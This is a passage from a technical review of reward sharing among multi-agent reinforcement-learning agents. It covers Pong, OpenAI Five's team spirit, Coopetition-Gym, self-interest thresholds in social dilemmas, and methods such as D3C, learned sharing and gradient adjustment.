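- The spreads come from ten games between the same two trained networks, so they do not show how a newly trained pair would behave.
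- The 2015 paper describes no correction for the size of the rewards, which were smaller overall near ρ = 0. In the 2017 version, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled them so that the learning signal was equally strong throughout. Wall bounces then stayed about equally frequent for all ρ from 0 to 1, so the peak at 0.25 was probably not a real effect of the incentives.
- The networks overestimated their prospects. In the zero-sum version, equally good agents should expect about 0 on average, but both networks usually predicted about 0.5. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that more accurate estimates might produce cooperation at higher values of ρ.

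Removing the opposed part of the rewards also does not determine what the agents will cooperate on. The researchers considered rewarding both agents whenever the ball went out, but expected nothing interesting to happen. That game would have been as cooperative as the one with ρ = −1, but the best joint strategy would have been to miss the ball as often as possible.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

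OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019, used an adjustable reward within a team. It played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base and each player controls one character, called a hero. In April 2019 it beat the world champions two games to none.

In Dota 2, heroes on a team win or lose together, but a game lasts about 45 minutes and the reward for winning comes only at the end. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI therefore added rewards for events during the game. Some rewards, such as 5 for a win, went to the whole team, while others went to a single hero, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold it collected and −1 for its own death. The individual rewards gave teammates mixed motives, since a hero could now earn more by taking gold that a teammate could have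 used better.

A parameter called team spirit, τ, controlled how much of the reward teammates shared:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)xᵢ + τx̄,

where xᵢ is what hero i earned itself and x̄ is the average over its team. With τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and with τ = 1 all five receive the average. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from every hero's reward. Sharing within a team does not change its average, so the two teams remained exactly opposed at every value of τ.

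Suppose a hero dies and nothing else happens. With τ = 0.3, the hero receives −0.76 and each teammate receives −0.06. With τ = 1, all five heroes on the team receive −0.2. In both cases, each of the five enemies receives 0.2, and the rewards of all ten heroes sum to zero.

Suppose a hero can give up 1 so that a teammate gains 2, with no effect on the enemy. The team gains 1 overall. The hero that gives up the 1 loses 0.64 if τ = 0.3 and 0.04 if τ = 0.8, but gains 0.2 if τ = 1. So even a high team spirit can leave some conflict between a hero's interests and its team's.

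### Why not share everything from the start?

Berner and colleagues wanted to end with τ = 1 because it rewards each hero for the whole team's success. They started with a lower value because sharing rewards makes it harder to tell whose actions produced them, a problem known as credit assignment.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the five heroes' own rewards vary independently and by the same amount, and an action affects only the reward of the hero that takes it. Sharing multiplies the action's effect on that hero's reward by 1 − 0.8τ and adds random variation from four teammates, each with weight τ/5. To measure the effect as precisely as it could without sharing, the hero needs

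1 + 4(τ/5)² / (1 − 0.8τ)²

times as many samples. This is 1.02 for τ = 0.3, 1.11 for τ = 0.5, 1.79 for τ = 0.8 and 5 for τ = 1. Most of the cost comes in the last step towards full sharing. In a real game, actions also affect teammates' rewards, which is the reason to share in the first place, so these numbers describe only the cost.

OpenAI tested several values of τ in smaller training runs. It measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on match results. Random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. The run with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, while τ = 0.5 was best at ratings of 150 and 175. This fits the idea that agents should first learn individual skills and then learn to work together. But the runs ended far below champion level, and the researchers only hypothesised that τ = 1 would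 be best later in training.

In the main training run, OpenAI raised team spirit (τ) from 0.3 to 1. It then used what it had learned to train a second system, Rerun, from scratch. Rerun started at 0.3, and OpenAI raised it to 0.8 around day 13, when its rating was 210. OpenAI planned to go on to 1, but Rerun matched the original system's skill before that stage, so full sharing (τ = 1) was not needed to play at that level. The run does not show how much team spirit contributed, because OpenAI also changed three other training settings during it.

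Rerun's skill fell once its agents began using an item called Divine Rapier, possibly because they shared too little of their rewards. The item falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up, including a teammate. The main run had no such drop in skill, but Berner and colleagues point out that it received the item only after τ had reached 1. They suspect that the item made rewards more variable and harder to predict, but they did not test this.

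Early in the project, OpenAI chose the team spirit value τ at random for each game and gave the network that value through a set of 128 learned numbers. It soon stopped doing this but could not easily remove the numbers, so it left them in place with a fixed setting. Much later, a team member found that replacing all 128 with zeros raised the system's win rate against the unchanged version to about 55%. Random changes in other directions always made play worse.

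The zeros did not mean "team spirit 0", so the result is not evidence that selfish heroes play better. Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was special. They thought training had missed the improvement because the change led to more wins but left the detailed rewards about the same. So those rewards were an imperfect guide to winning, regardless of how the heroes shared them.

OpenAI also replaced the detailed rewards with rewards for only wins and losses. Teammates then always had the same reward, so team spirit made no difference. The agents learned much more slowly but reached a rating of 155, comfortably above the hand-written program. They played poorly early in each game but learned to coordinate later fights. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing rewards, because the rewards also came much later.

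Another approach is to keep the reward fully shared, so that no agent has a reason to put itself ahead of the team, and to improve the learning signal by estimating each agent's contribution. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits a model to the team's score, splits the model's output into a weighted sum of one part per agent, and trains each agent on its own part. *COSAC* (2026) tests a related method on a small problem where the researchers can calculate every agent's true contribution. The method's estimates became less accurate as the agents' effects on the reward depended more on one another, but were still the most accurate of the methods compared.

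### Three kinds of reward in twenty environments

Pong and Dota 2 are single games, and each project used one learning method. *Coopetition-Gym v1* covers much more ground, with 16 training algorithms and 20 environments of two to six agents. At each step, every agent decides how much of its resources to put into cooperation, and the environment calculates a payoff for each. The researchers then turned the payoffs into rewards in three ways:

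- Private: each agent receives only its own payoff.
- Integrated: each agent receives its own payoff plus a weighted share of every other agent's. The weights represent how much one party depends on another.
- Cooperative: every agent receives the average payoff.

The weights in the integrated version can differ between partners. In an environment based on a joint venture between Samsung and Sony to make LCD screens, Sony's agent gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86, while Samsung's agent gives Sony's a weight of 0.64. Some conflict therefore remains, because an action that raises Samsung's payoff by 1 and lowers Sony's by 1.5 still increases the reward of Samsung's agent by 0.04.

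Seven of the algorithms used independent learning and nine used centralised training. In 11 of the 20 environments, the type that did better changed between private and integrated rewards. In nine of those 11, independent learning did better with private rewards and centralised training did better with integrated rewards. In a model of Apple's App Store, for example, with private rewards the best independent learner earned 8.1% more than the best centralised method, but it earned 1.7% less with integrated rewards and 3.5% less with cooperative rewards. The paper's opening summary of this result gives the opposite direction, but its table, figure and detailed discussion match the numbers given here.

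The direction fits what is known about credit assignment. When an agent's reward includes other agents' payoffs, that reward depends more on what the others do. Centralised training, unlike independent learning, can take this into account.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because even with integrated rewards, independent learning was still ahead by 7.7% in the environments about trust and 11.8% in those about collective action. Centralised training led by 4.8% in environments where agents' payoffs depended on one another in a fixed way. Its 2.9% lead in the environments about reciprocity was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper suggests that centralised training does worse where agents' actions change trust or loyalty over time, because what it has to estimate then keeps changing.

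There are two reasons for caution about the 11 reversals. First, the count includes changes of any size, and some gaps were small, such as the 1.7% in the App Store model. Second, the comparison changes more than the amount of sharing. The paper attributes the reversals to the inclusion of partners' payoffs, but in three of the four groups of environments, its formula for integrated rewards also adds a term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity, which the private reward lacks.

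It is even harder to tell whether sharing made the agents cooperate more. The paper compares returns under integrated and private rewards to calculate what percentage of each algorithm's return came from including other agents' payoffs. The median was 59.7% in the collective-action environments and 24.2% in those about trust. But including partners' payoffs raises the return even if no agent changes its behaviour. If two agents each earn 100 and give each other's payoff a weight of 0.5, both have an integrated return of 150, and this method attributes a third of it to sharing.

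With n agents, equal payoffs and full weights, the same arithmetic gives 1 − 1/n, which roughly matches the growth with group size that the paper reports in the collective-action environments. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from how rewards are counted. Comparing the agents' total payoffs before any sharing would measure the benefit better. The problem does not affect the comparisons between algorithm families, since both receive the same kind of reward.

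In an environment based on the Apache open-source software project, three related algorithms, including MADDPG, stopped learning altogether in all 78 runs with integrated or cooperative rewards, because their calculations no longer produced valid numbers. With private rewards, this happened in only 4 of 39 runs. Sharing rewards does not seem to be the underlying cause, since all 135 runs in a shorter follow-up failed at the same early step, including those with private rewards. The paper's explanation is that the algorithms were unstable from the start, and that in the longer runs they collected more experience before their first update, which let most of the runs with private rewards avoid the failure.

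### Converting between the settings

These experiments describe sharing in different ways, but most of their settings can be expressed as a self-interest share, s, the fraction of its own reward that an agent keeps when the rest is divided equally among the others. With team spirit, an agent keeps 1 − τ of its reward directly and gets back τ/n through the team average. Adding these gives

s = 1 − τ(n − 1)/n.

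Each of the other agents receives τ/n. For a team of five, s = 1 − 0.8τ, so raising τ from 0.3 to 1 in OpenAI Five lowered s from 0.76 to 0.2. The formula for converting s back to τ is τ = (1 − s)n/(n − 1).

The lower half of the Pong scale can also be converted to s. In the version with ρ = 0, an agent receives −1 for missing the ball and nothing for scoring. If each agent also bears a fraction w of its opponent's loss, the scorer receives −w, so ρ = −w. Rescaling an agent's rewards does not affect its choices, so only the ratio between the weights on its own and its opponent's losses matters, and s = 1/(1 + w) = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is above 0, w is negative and each agent gains from the other's loss, which no division of rewards can produce.

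The same method works for integrated rewards if every agent gives every other agent's payoff the same weight D. Then s = 1/(1 + (n − 1)D). With unequal weights, as in the Samsung and Sony environment, no single value of s describes both agents.

| Experiment | Setting | Agents sharing rewards | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | ρ = 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pong | ρ = −0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Pong | ρ = −0.75 | 2 | 0.57 |
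| Pong | ρ = −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI Five | τ = 0.3 | 5 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI Five, Rerun | τ = 0.8 | 5 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI Five | τ = 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Coopetition-Gym | Private | Any number | 1 |
| Coopetition-Gym | Cooperative | n | 1/n |

The sudden change in Pong therefore happened between s = 0.67 and s = 0.57. How much sharing a given value of s represents depends on the number of agents. With two agents, s = 0.5 is full sharing, and their interests are identical. With five, it corresponds to τ = 0.625, and each agent still gives its own reward four times the weight of any one teammate's.

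## How much reward must agents share before cooperation pays?

With the experiments on one scale, we can ask more precisely how small an agent's self-interest share, s, must be before cooperating becomes its best choice. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out this threshold for matrix games in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. The same researchers later estimated it for Clean Up and Commons Harvest by training agents, and other groups have built methods that learn how much reward to share.

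### From temptation to threshold

In a reward exchange, all agents agree before the game to keep a fraction s of their rewards and to divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i ends up with

r′ᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards),

where n is the number of agents and rᵢ is what the game pays agent i. The exchange only moves reward between agents, so the total for any given outcome stays the same. Social preferences, which the next section covers, instead add a term to an agent's own training reward and take nothing from the others.

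Two rules generate the payoffs of the running Prisoner's Dilemma: an agent earns 1 by defecting, and it gives its partner 3 by cooperating. Under a reward exchange, a defector keeps only s of the 1 it earns, and it loses its share, 1 − s, of the 3 that its partner would have received. Cooperating is therefore better if

3(1 − s) > s, which means s < 3/4.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | s = 1 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.7 |
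|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 2.8, 1.2 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

At s = 0.75, each agent is indifferent between its two actions. At s = 0.7, cooperating earns an agent 3 instead of 2.8 against a cooperator, and 1.2 instead of 1 against a defector, so cooperating is dominant.

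Splitting the rewards into a common and an opposed part gives the same threshold. With two agents, exchanging rewards leaves the common part unchanged and multiplies the opposed part by 2s − 1. At s = 0.75 the opposed part is half its original size, so an agent that defects gains 1 there instead of 2, which cancels the 1 it loses in the common part.

Willis and colleagues call the limiting value the symmetrical self-interest level, s*. A high s* means that agents need to share only a little before cooperating earns them more than defecting. Both the Stag Hunt and Chicken have an s* of 2/3, but the exchange has to remove fear in the Stag Hunt and greed in Chicken. In the Stag Hunt, an agent facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 3(1 − s) by cooperating, so it cooperates if s is below 2/3. In Chicken, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 1 + 3s by defecting, so it also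 cooperates if s is below 2/3.

The Stag Hunt requires more sharing than the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt is an equilibrium without any sharing. This is because s* requires cooperating to be best whatever the other agents do, so that an agent doesn't need to trust its partner.

### Why the threshold falls in larger groups

Suppose n agents play, and each cooperator's 3 goes in equal parts to the other n − 1. A cooperator gets back a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of that 3, so it cooperates if s < 3(1 − s)/(n − 1). This gives

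s* = 3/(n + 2).

| Number of agents | s* | s under full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With 100 agents, each would have to give away 97% of its reward. In every row, an agent at the threshold counts its own reward exactly three times as much as any other single agent's. The share it keeps falls as the group grows because it has to share with more agents.

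The fall in s* also depends on a cooperator's 3 being divided among the other agents. If cooperating instead gave 3 to every other agent, the total benefit would grow with the group and s* would stay at 3/4. Larger groups therefore need to share more reward to make cooperation worthwhile when the benefit of each cooperative act is spread more thinly.

### Sharing with the agents who matter

Equal sharing wastes reward when some agents have no effect on each other. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with a cyclical game for three agents. Defecting earns a reward of 1, while cooperating gives a reward of 3 to one other agent. Agent 1 helps agent 2, agent 2 helps agent 3, and agent 3 helps agent 1. Under equal sharing, agent 1 gets back only half of what agent 2 gives away, because the other half goes to agent 3. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward, cooperating earns more than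 defecting when s < 3(1 − s)/2, so the threshold is s = 3/5.

A transfer matrix allows unequal sharing. Each row lists how one agent divides its reward, and the entries in a row add up to 1. For the cyclical game, the best matrix is:

| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From agent 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| From agent 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| From agent 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each agent gives part of its reward only to the agent whose cooperation benefits it. The condition for cooperation is then the same as in the two-agent game, so every agent can keep 3/4 of its own reward. The general self-interest level, g*, is the largest share that every agent can keep when the agents may use any reward-transfer matrix. In the cyclical game, g* remains 3/4 for any number of agents, while s* falls to 1/4 with ten.

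Targeted sharing helps less when more agents affect one another. If each agent affects everyone equally, g* and s* are the same. In a ring where an agent's influence halves with each step of distance, g* levels off at 3/7, or about 0.43, as the ring grows. Each agent needs to share reward with only its two nearest neighbours, because agents farther away already have enough reason to cooperate from the reward their own neighbours share with them.

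Finding the best matrix is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but solving it requires checking every combination of actions. On a laptop, this took 0.02 seconds for one test game with eight players and 86 seconds with 17. The time roughly tripled with each added player.

Equal sharing also doesn't determine which agents should do a job. In a game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, social welfare is highest when exactly two of three agents cooperate. At s = 3/5, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators are equilibria, but the agents still need to settle on one. If they choose one in advance, a transfer matrix can make it dominant, but this requires much more sharing (g* is only 3/11).

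### Two other measures of the gap

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) defined an earlier measure, the selfishness level α. It is the smallest fraction of social welfare that must be added to each player's reward to make a social optimum a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player then gets 3 + 6α from mutual cooperation and 4 + 4α from defecting on a cooperator. These are equal at α = 1/2, which is the game's selfishness level.

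The price of anarchy here is the best possible total reward divided by the total reward in the worst equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 6/2 = 3.

| Game | Price of anarchy | Selfishness level α | Self-interest level s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The Stag Hunt shows how the measures differ. Its price of anarchy is the highest of the three games because its worst equilibrium yields far less total reward than the best outcome. Its selfishness level is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Its s* is below 1 because agents that fear defection still need a reason to cooperate. In the other two games, α and s* contain the same information. If an agent receives α times the total reward on top of its own, its own reward counts (1 + α)/α times as much as its partner's. This ratio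 is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Chicken.

The price of anarchy measures how much agents lose but is little help in deciding how to change their behaviour. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) point out in *D3C* that it also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to every reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 1.18, but doesn't change α, s* or how much an agent gains by defecting.

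Some games have no useful threshold. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level of the Tragedy of the Commons is infinite. Suppose two agents each choose how much to take from a shared resource, and an agent that takes x earns x times (1 − the total taken). Welfare is highest when each takes 1/4. If one agent takes slightly more, say by ε, it gains about ε/4, while the two together lose only ε². With less than full sharing (any s above 1/2), the agent therefore still benefits from taking more if ε is small enough. As agents share more, overuse shrinks gradually, but it disappears only with full sharing.

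### Estimating the threshold by training

Clean Up and Commons Harvest have no payoff table from which to calculate s*. In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated it by continuing the experiment in which they had added agents one at a time without sharing. They introduced reward exchange and lowered s in nine steps, from weighting an agent's own reward 20 times as heavily as any other agent's to weighting them equally. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps, and the researchers repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

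They deliberately started the exchange with agents that had learned to act selfishly. If even those agents switch to cooperating at some value of s, cooperation is probably where learning leads from any starting point. The estimate of s* is the largest value at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any value of s. Near the threshold, the average totals for seven agents, with the standard deviation across seeds, were:

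| Weight on own reward : on each other agent's | s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 5 : 2 | 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 5 : 3 | 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

The estimated s* is at least 0.29 but below 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and at least 0.25 but below 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents therefore had to give away about 71% and 75% of their rewards, respectively. This is equivalent to a team spirit, the sharing parameter in OpenAI Five, of about 0.82 and 0.88.

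The result is clear in Commons Harvest, where the average total nearly doubles between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29 and the variation between seeds shrinks sharply. In Clean Up the change is more gradual, and the estimate depends on the statistical cut-off. The researchers counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value at s = 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29 in both environments.

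A gradual change is plausible when agents can cooperate to different degrees. Suppose four agents can pay into a fund that they later split equally. The fund triples the first part of each contribution but only doubles the rest. An agent pays in the first part if s is below 3/4, but pays in everything only if s is below 1/2. Cleaning a river may work similarly, with the first bit of cleaning worth more than the last.

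The threshold also depends on what the agents can learn. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared their rewards collected fewer apples in total than one agent collected alone. All seven would have earned more if one had harvested as the lone agent did and the other six had stayed in a corner.

### A full-time cleaner, and why partial sharing did best

In recordings from Clean Up before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples growing. After training with the exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples.

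Without sharing, the cleaner would receive nothing. At s = 0.25, it receives an eighth of every apple that the other six agents pick. If they pick 4,613 in total, the average at that setting, the cleaner receives about 577 and each harvester about 673 on average. Sharing therefore gives the cleaner almost as much as a harvester for a job that others could otherwise exploit.

As a check, Willis and colleagues trained new groups without gradually adding agents or lowering s. Each agent started with a policy trained alone in the environment. They compared four settings: no sharing, the estimated s*, a slightly higher s, and full sharing. Agents that shared nothing did not learn to cooperate. Agents in the other three settings did, though more slowly at the higher s, and the estimated s* gave the best results in both environments. An s above the threshold can therefore be enough for agents that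 have not yet learned to act selfishly.

The researchers suggest that partial sharing beat full sharing because each agent's reward still depended mainly on its own actions, which made credit assignment easier. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but the simple calculation from the previous section supports it. With seven agents, full sharing takes seven times as many samples as no sharing, while sharing at s = 0.29 takes about twice as many and at s = 0.25 about 2.5 times as many.

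### When sharing has nothing to fix

In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, reward exchange did not raise the total reward, and performance fell slightly as sharing increased, even though the environment looks like a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow.

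To find out why, the researchers combined cooperative and selfish policies in different proportions. Total reward was highest with one selfish agent, so switching to cooperation did not always help the group, and the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma. Agents also generally earned more for themselves with the cooperative policies. An agent that eats a green mushroom immediately gets only 0.4, but more green mushrooms grow, and the agent gains again whenever others eat them.

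Agents that trained in the full group from the start missed this delayed benefit and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that trained first in smaller groups learned to value green ones, perhaps because a green mushroom gives each agent a reward of 1 when there are only two. A group can therefore do poorly because its agents fail to learn. Sharing rewards does not fix this and can even make learning harder.

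### Letting agents find their own sharing pattern

A single s cannot use the structure of a game, and calculating the best transfer matrix requires the full payoff table. D3C, the method that Gemp and colleagues introduced, lets agents adjust a transfer matrix as they learn. Each agent controls its own row and starts by keeping 99% of its reward. It then repeats four steps:

1. It changes its row slightly in a random direction.
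2. It trains with the changed row for a short, random period of k steps.
3. It compares G, its average return after sharing in this period, with G₀, the average in the previous one, and calculates ρ = max(0, (G₀ − G)/k + ε).
4. It moves its row in the opposite direction to the random change, by an amount proportional to ρ.

With ε = 0, an agent changes its sharing only when its return has fallen. In the games Clean Up and Coins, the researchers set ε to 100, so agents kept changing their sharing unless their returns rose steeply. They derived the rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy, calculated only for the small range of policies that agents pass through while learning. Agents must broadcast their rewards to one another but don't need to know the others' policies.

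D3C addresses problems like the one in the traffic experiment, where four drivers spread over two routes each take 65 minutes. A new shortcut is always the faster choice for each driver, but when all four take it, the journey takes 80 minutes. Selfish learners reached this equilibrium, while D3C brought the average journey time close to the best possible. The experiment used exact gradients instead of random trials because the problem was small.

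In Coins, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Counting only these immediate rewards, an agent does better to leave the other's coins alone if s is below 2/3. D3C came close to the returns of fully cooperative agents, but in many runs the agents learned to cooperate, became more selfish, took each other's coins for a while, and then returned to cooperating.

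In a five-agent version of Clean Up, D3C raised both total and individual rewards compared with selfish training. Agents that trained on the total reward always split into three harvesters and two cleaners, and the cleaners earned nothing from apples. D3C agents took turns, so all of them earned something. Willis and colleagues object that D3C did not match the total reward of fully cooperative agents, and that a low price of anarchy does not help agents choose between several good equilibria.

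D3C can also find teams. In a simulated election, two parties with two candidates each competed for one office, and attacks within a party hurt both of its candidates. After training, each candidate weighted its own result and its party colleague's at about 0.46 each, and each opponent's at about 0.04. The parties remained in conflict, whereas a single level of sharing for all four candidates would have weakened that conflict.

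In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021), each agent has an upper policy for sharing reward and a lower policy for acting. At every step, the upper policy sets the fraction wᵢⱼ of agent i's reward that goes to each neighbour j, with the fractions, including what the agent keeps, adding up to 1. It learns to maximise the total reward of all agents. The lower policy chooses actions to maximise the agent's own reward after sharing, Σⱼ wⱼᵢrⱼ. The two policies take turns learning. Neighbours exchange observations, rewards and sharing fractions. During training they also pass back gradients, which show how a change in the fractions would affect their expected rewards.

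The researchers compared the method with the same learner without sharing and with fixed sharing:

| Test | No sharing | Fixed sharing | Learned sharing | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle, 20 agents: average reward per step (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Traffic lights, 36 junctions: red lights per vehicle and junction (lower is better) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
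| Traffic lights, 33 junctions in Shenzhen | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

In Jungle, an agent earns 1 by eating and 2 by attacking another agent, and the attacked agent loses 4. An agent's neighbours change as it moves, so a fixed sharing pattern soon gives reward to the wrong agents. In the 36-junction traffic test, most agents shared more of their reward during the two rush hours, when queues at one junction affected the next more strongly. The gains over fixed sharing suggest that the right amount of sharing depends on the situation within a game as well as on the game itself.

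In D3C, an agent adjusts how much it shares based on its own return. In Learning to Share, the upper policies are designed to serve the group. This design suits a city that owns all its traffic lights, but it doesn't explain why separate owners would want their agents to share.

### Changing the gradients instead of the rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, leave the rewards alone and change how agents learn from them. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, here the negative of the reward. Their method, Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA), replaces the usual gradient with

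g_c + λ(g + H_c g_c).

Here g contains the gradient of each agent's own loss, g_c is the gradient of the collective loss, and H_c contains its second derivatives. The product H_c g_c points in the direction in which the collective gradient grows fastest. The size of λ is fixed, but its sign can change at each step. The researchers prove that, near a point where the collective gradient is zero, the right sign pulls learning towards the point if the point is stable and pushes learning away if the point is unstable.

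In a two-agent public goods game with a maximum total reward of 3, AgA averaged 2.90 over 50 runs, compared with 2.81 for training on the collective loss alone and 2.32 for selfish training. AgA also had the highest total reward in Harvest and in five-agent Clean Up, where it beat the next-best method by about 56%, but the results for these two games come from only three runs each. In a version of the video game StarCraft II that rewarded each of ten units for the damage it did itself, AgA won 92.6% of battles, more than any other method tested.

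AgA needs centralised training with access to both individual and collective losses. In the public goods game, each AgA step took 2.7 times as long as a step of selfish training, but AgA needed about a third as many steps, so its total training time was slightly shorter.

In Clean Up and Harvest, AgA's higher equality scores may come partly from an equality term in the collective loss, which most of the competing methods lacked. The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers mostly used λ = 100, which gives the agents' own gradients 100 times the weight of the collective gradient in the formula. Their test of choosing the sign does not show how much each of the other parts contributes.

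More importantly, cooperation is less stable under AgA than under reward exchange. AgA may lead two agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it leaves the payoff table unchanged, so defecting is still dominant. An owner who retrained one agent on its own reward would gain. With a reward exchange at s = 0.7, the owner would gain nothing from the same retraining as long as the exchange remained in force.

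### Who makes agents keep the agreement?

The main objection to reward exchange is that, without enforcement, keeping the promise to share becomes a new Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents agree to s = 0.7 and both cooperate, so each receives 3. If one stops sharing but still receives its partner's share, it gets 3.9. If it also defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets nothing.

Willis and colleagues accept that agents must be able to make binding commitments. They point to legal contracts, smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) and agents that can inspect one another's code as ways to do this. In their view, reward exchange has the advantage of needing only one agreement, made before the game. Contracts on particular actions, covered in a later section, have to specify what each agent should do in many situations.

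A binding promise to share reward can benefit both agents even if only one makes it. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 commits to giving agent 2 40% of its reward, and agent 2 commits to nothing. Cooperating is now dominant for agent 2, because it adds 3 to agent 1's reward and gets back 1.2, which is more than the 1 it gives up by cooperating. Agent 1 still defects. Agent 1 ends up with 2.4 and agent 2 with 1.6. Both get more than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection without the promise, although their total is 4 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

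Some agents would still refuse to sign. In Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway can get 4 by defecting, but only 3 under the agreement. The researchers concede that no exchange is rational for every possible belief in games like this. D3C does not require agents' consent. Gemp and colleagues note that when rewards are negative, an agent that "shares" passes its losses to others, who cannot refuse them. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023), discussed in a later section, agents trade stakes in each other's rewards only if both sides agree.

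Gemp and colleagues prove that agents using D3C end up better off than those that refuse to take part, but only for their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that version, each agent does better when the others defect on one another, so cooperation among the others hurts an agent that stays out. The proof does not apply to the running example, where a defector gains from a partner's cooperation.

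Reward exchange also requires a common currency that all agents value equally. Doubling agent 2's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes neither agent's preferences, but it lowers s* from 3/4 to 3/5, because agent 2 now gains 2 by defecting while agent 1 still loses only 3. Willis and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation without offering a way round it. They also leave open how to divide the gains fairly. If one agent's rewards are about three times as large as the other's, their solution gives both agents the same amount after the exchange, and the agent with the larger rewards could reasonably object.

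Both requirements are easy to meet in a simulation, because the designer sets the units and the training program makes the transfers. Outside simulations, agreements also affect people who are not part of them. Willis and colleagues suggest that countries could exchange part of their fishing profits so that each has less reason to overfish. Competing firms that exchanged profits would have less reason to undercut each other's prices, so their customers would pay more.

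## Can agents be trained to care about what others receive?

A social preference makes an agent's training reward depend on what other agents receive. Unlike a reward exchange, it transfers nothing between them. Suppose an agent in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example cooperates while its partner defects. Under an exchange with s = 0.7, the agent receives 1.2 of its partner's 4. With a social preference that gives the partner's reward a weight of 0.3, the agent's training reward is also 1.2, but the agent actually receives 0 and the partner keeps all 4.

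### Adding the partner's reward

The simplest design is the prosocial reward, which replaces agent i's reward rᵢ with

uᵢ = (1 − w)rᵢ + wrⱼ,

where rⱼ is the partner's reward. An agent with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with w = 1 ignores its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, applied this to games in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the difficulty is getting learners to reach it.

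Whether they reach it depends on how often each expects the other to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt described earlier (4 each for mutual cooperation, 3 and 0 when one defects, 1 each for mutual defection), a selfish agent does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than half the time. With a prosocial reward, the break-even frequency is

p = (1 − 3w)/2,

which is 0.2 at w = 0.2 and zero at w = 1/3. A lower break-even point means that more starting points lead to cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's weight has this effect in every two-player Stag Hunt, and that a large enough weight in just one agent makes mutual cooperation the only place where learning settles. One agent is enough because both rank the two equilibria the same way. Once one cooperates reliably, a selfish partner does best by joining in.

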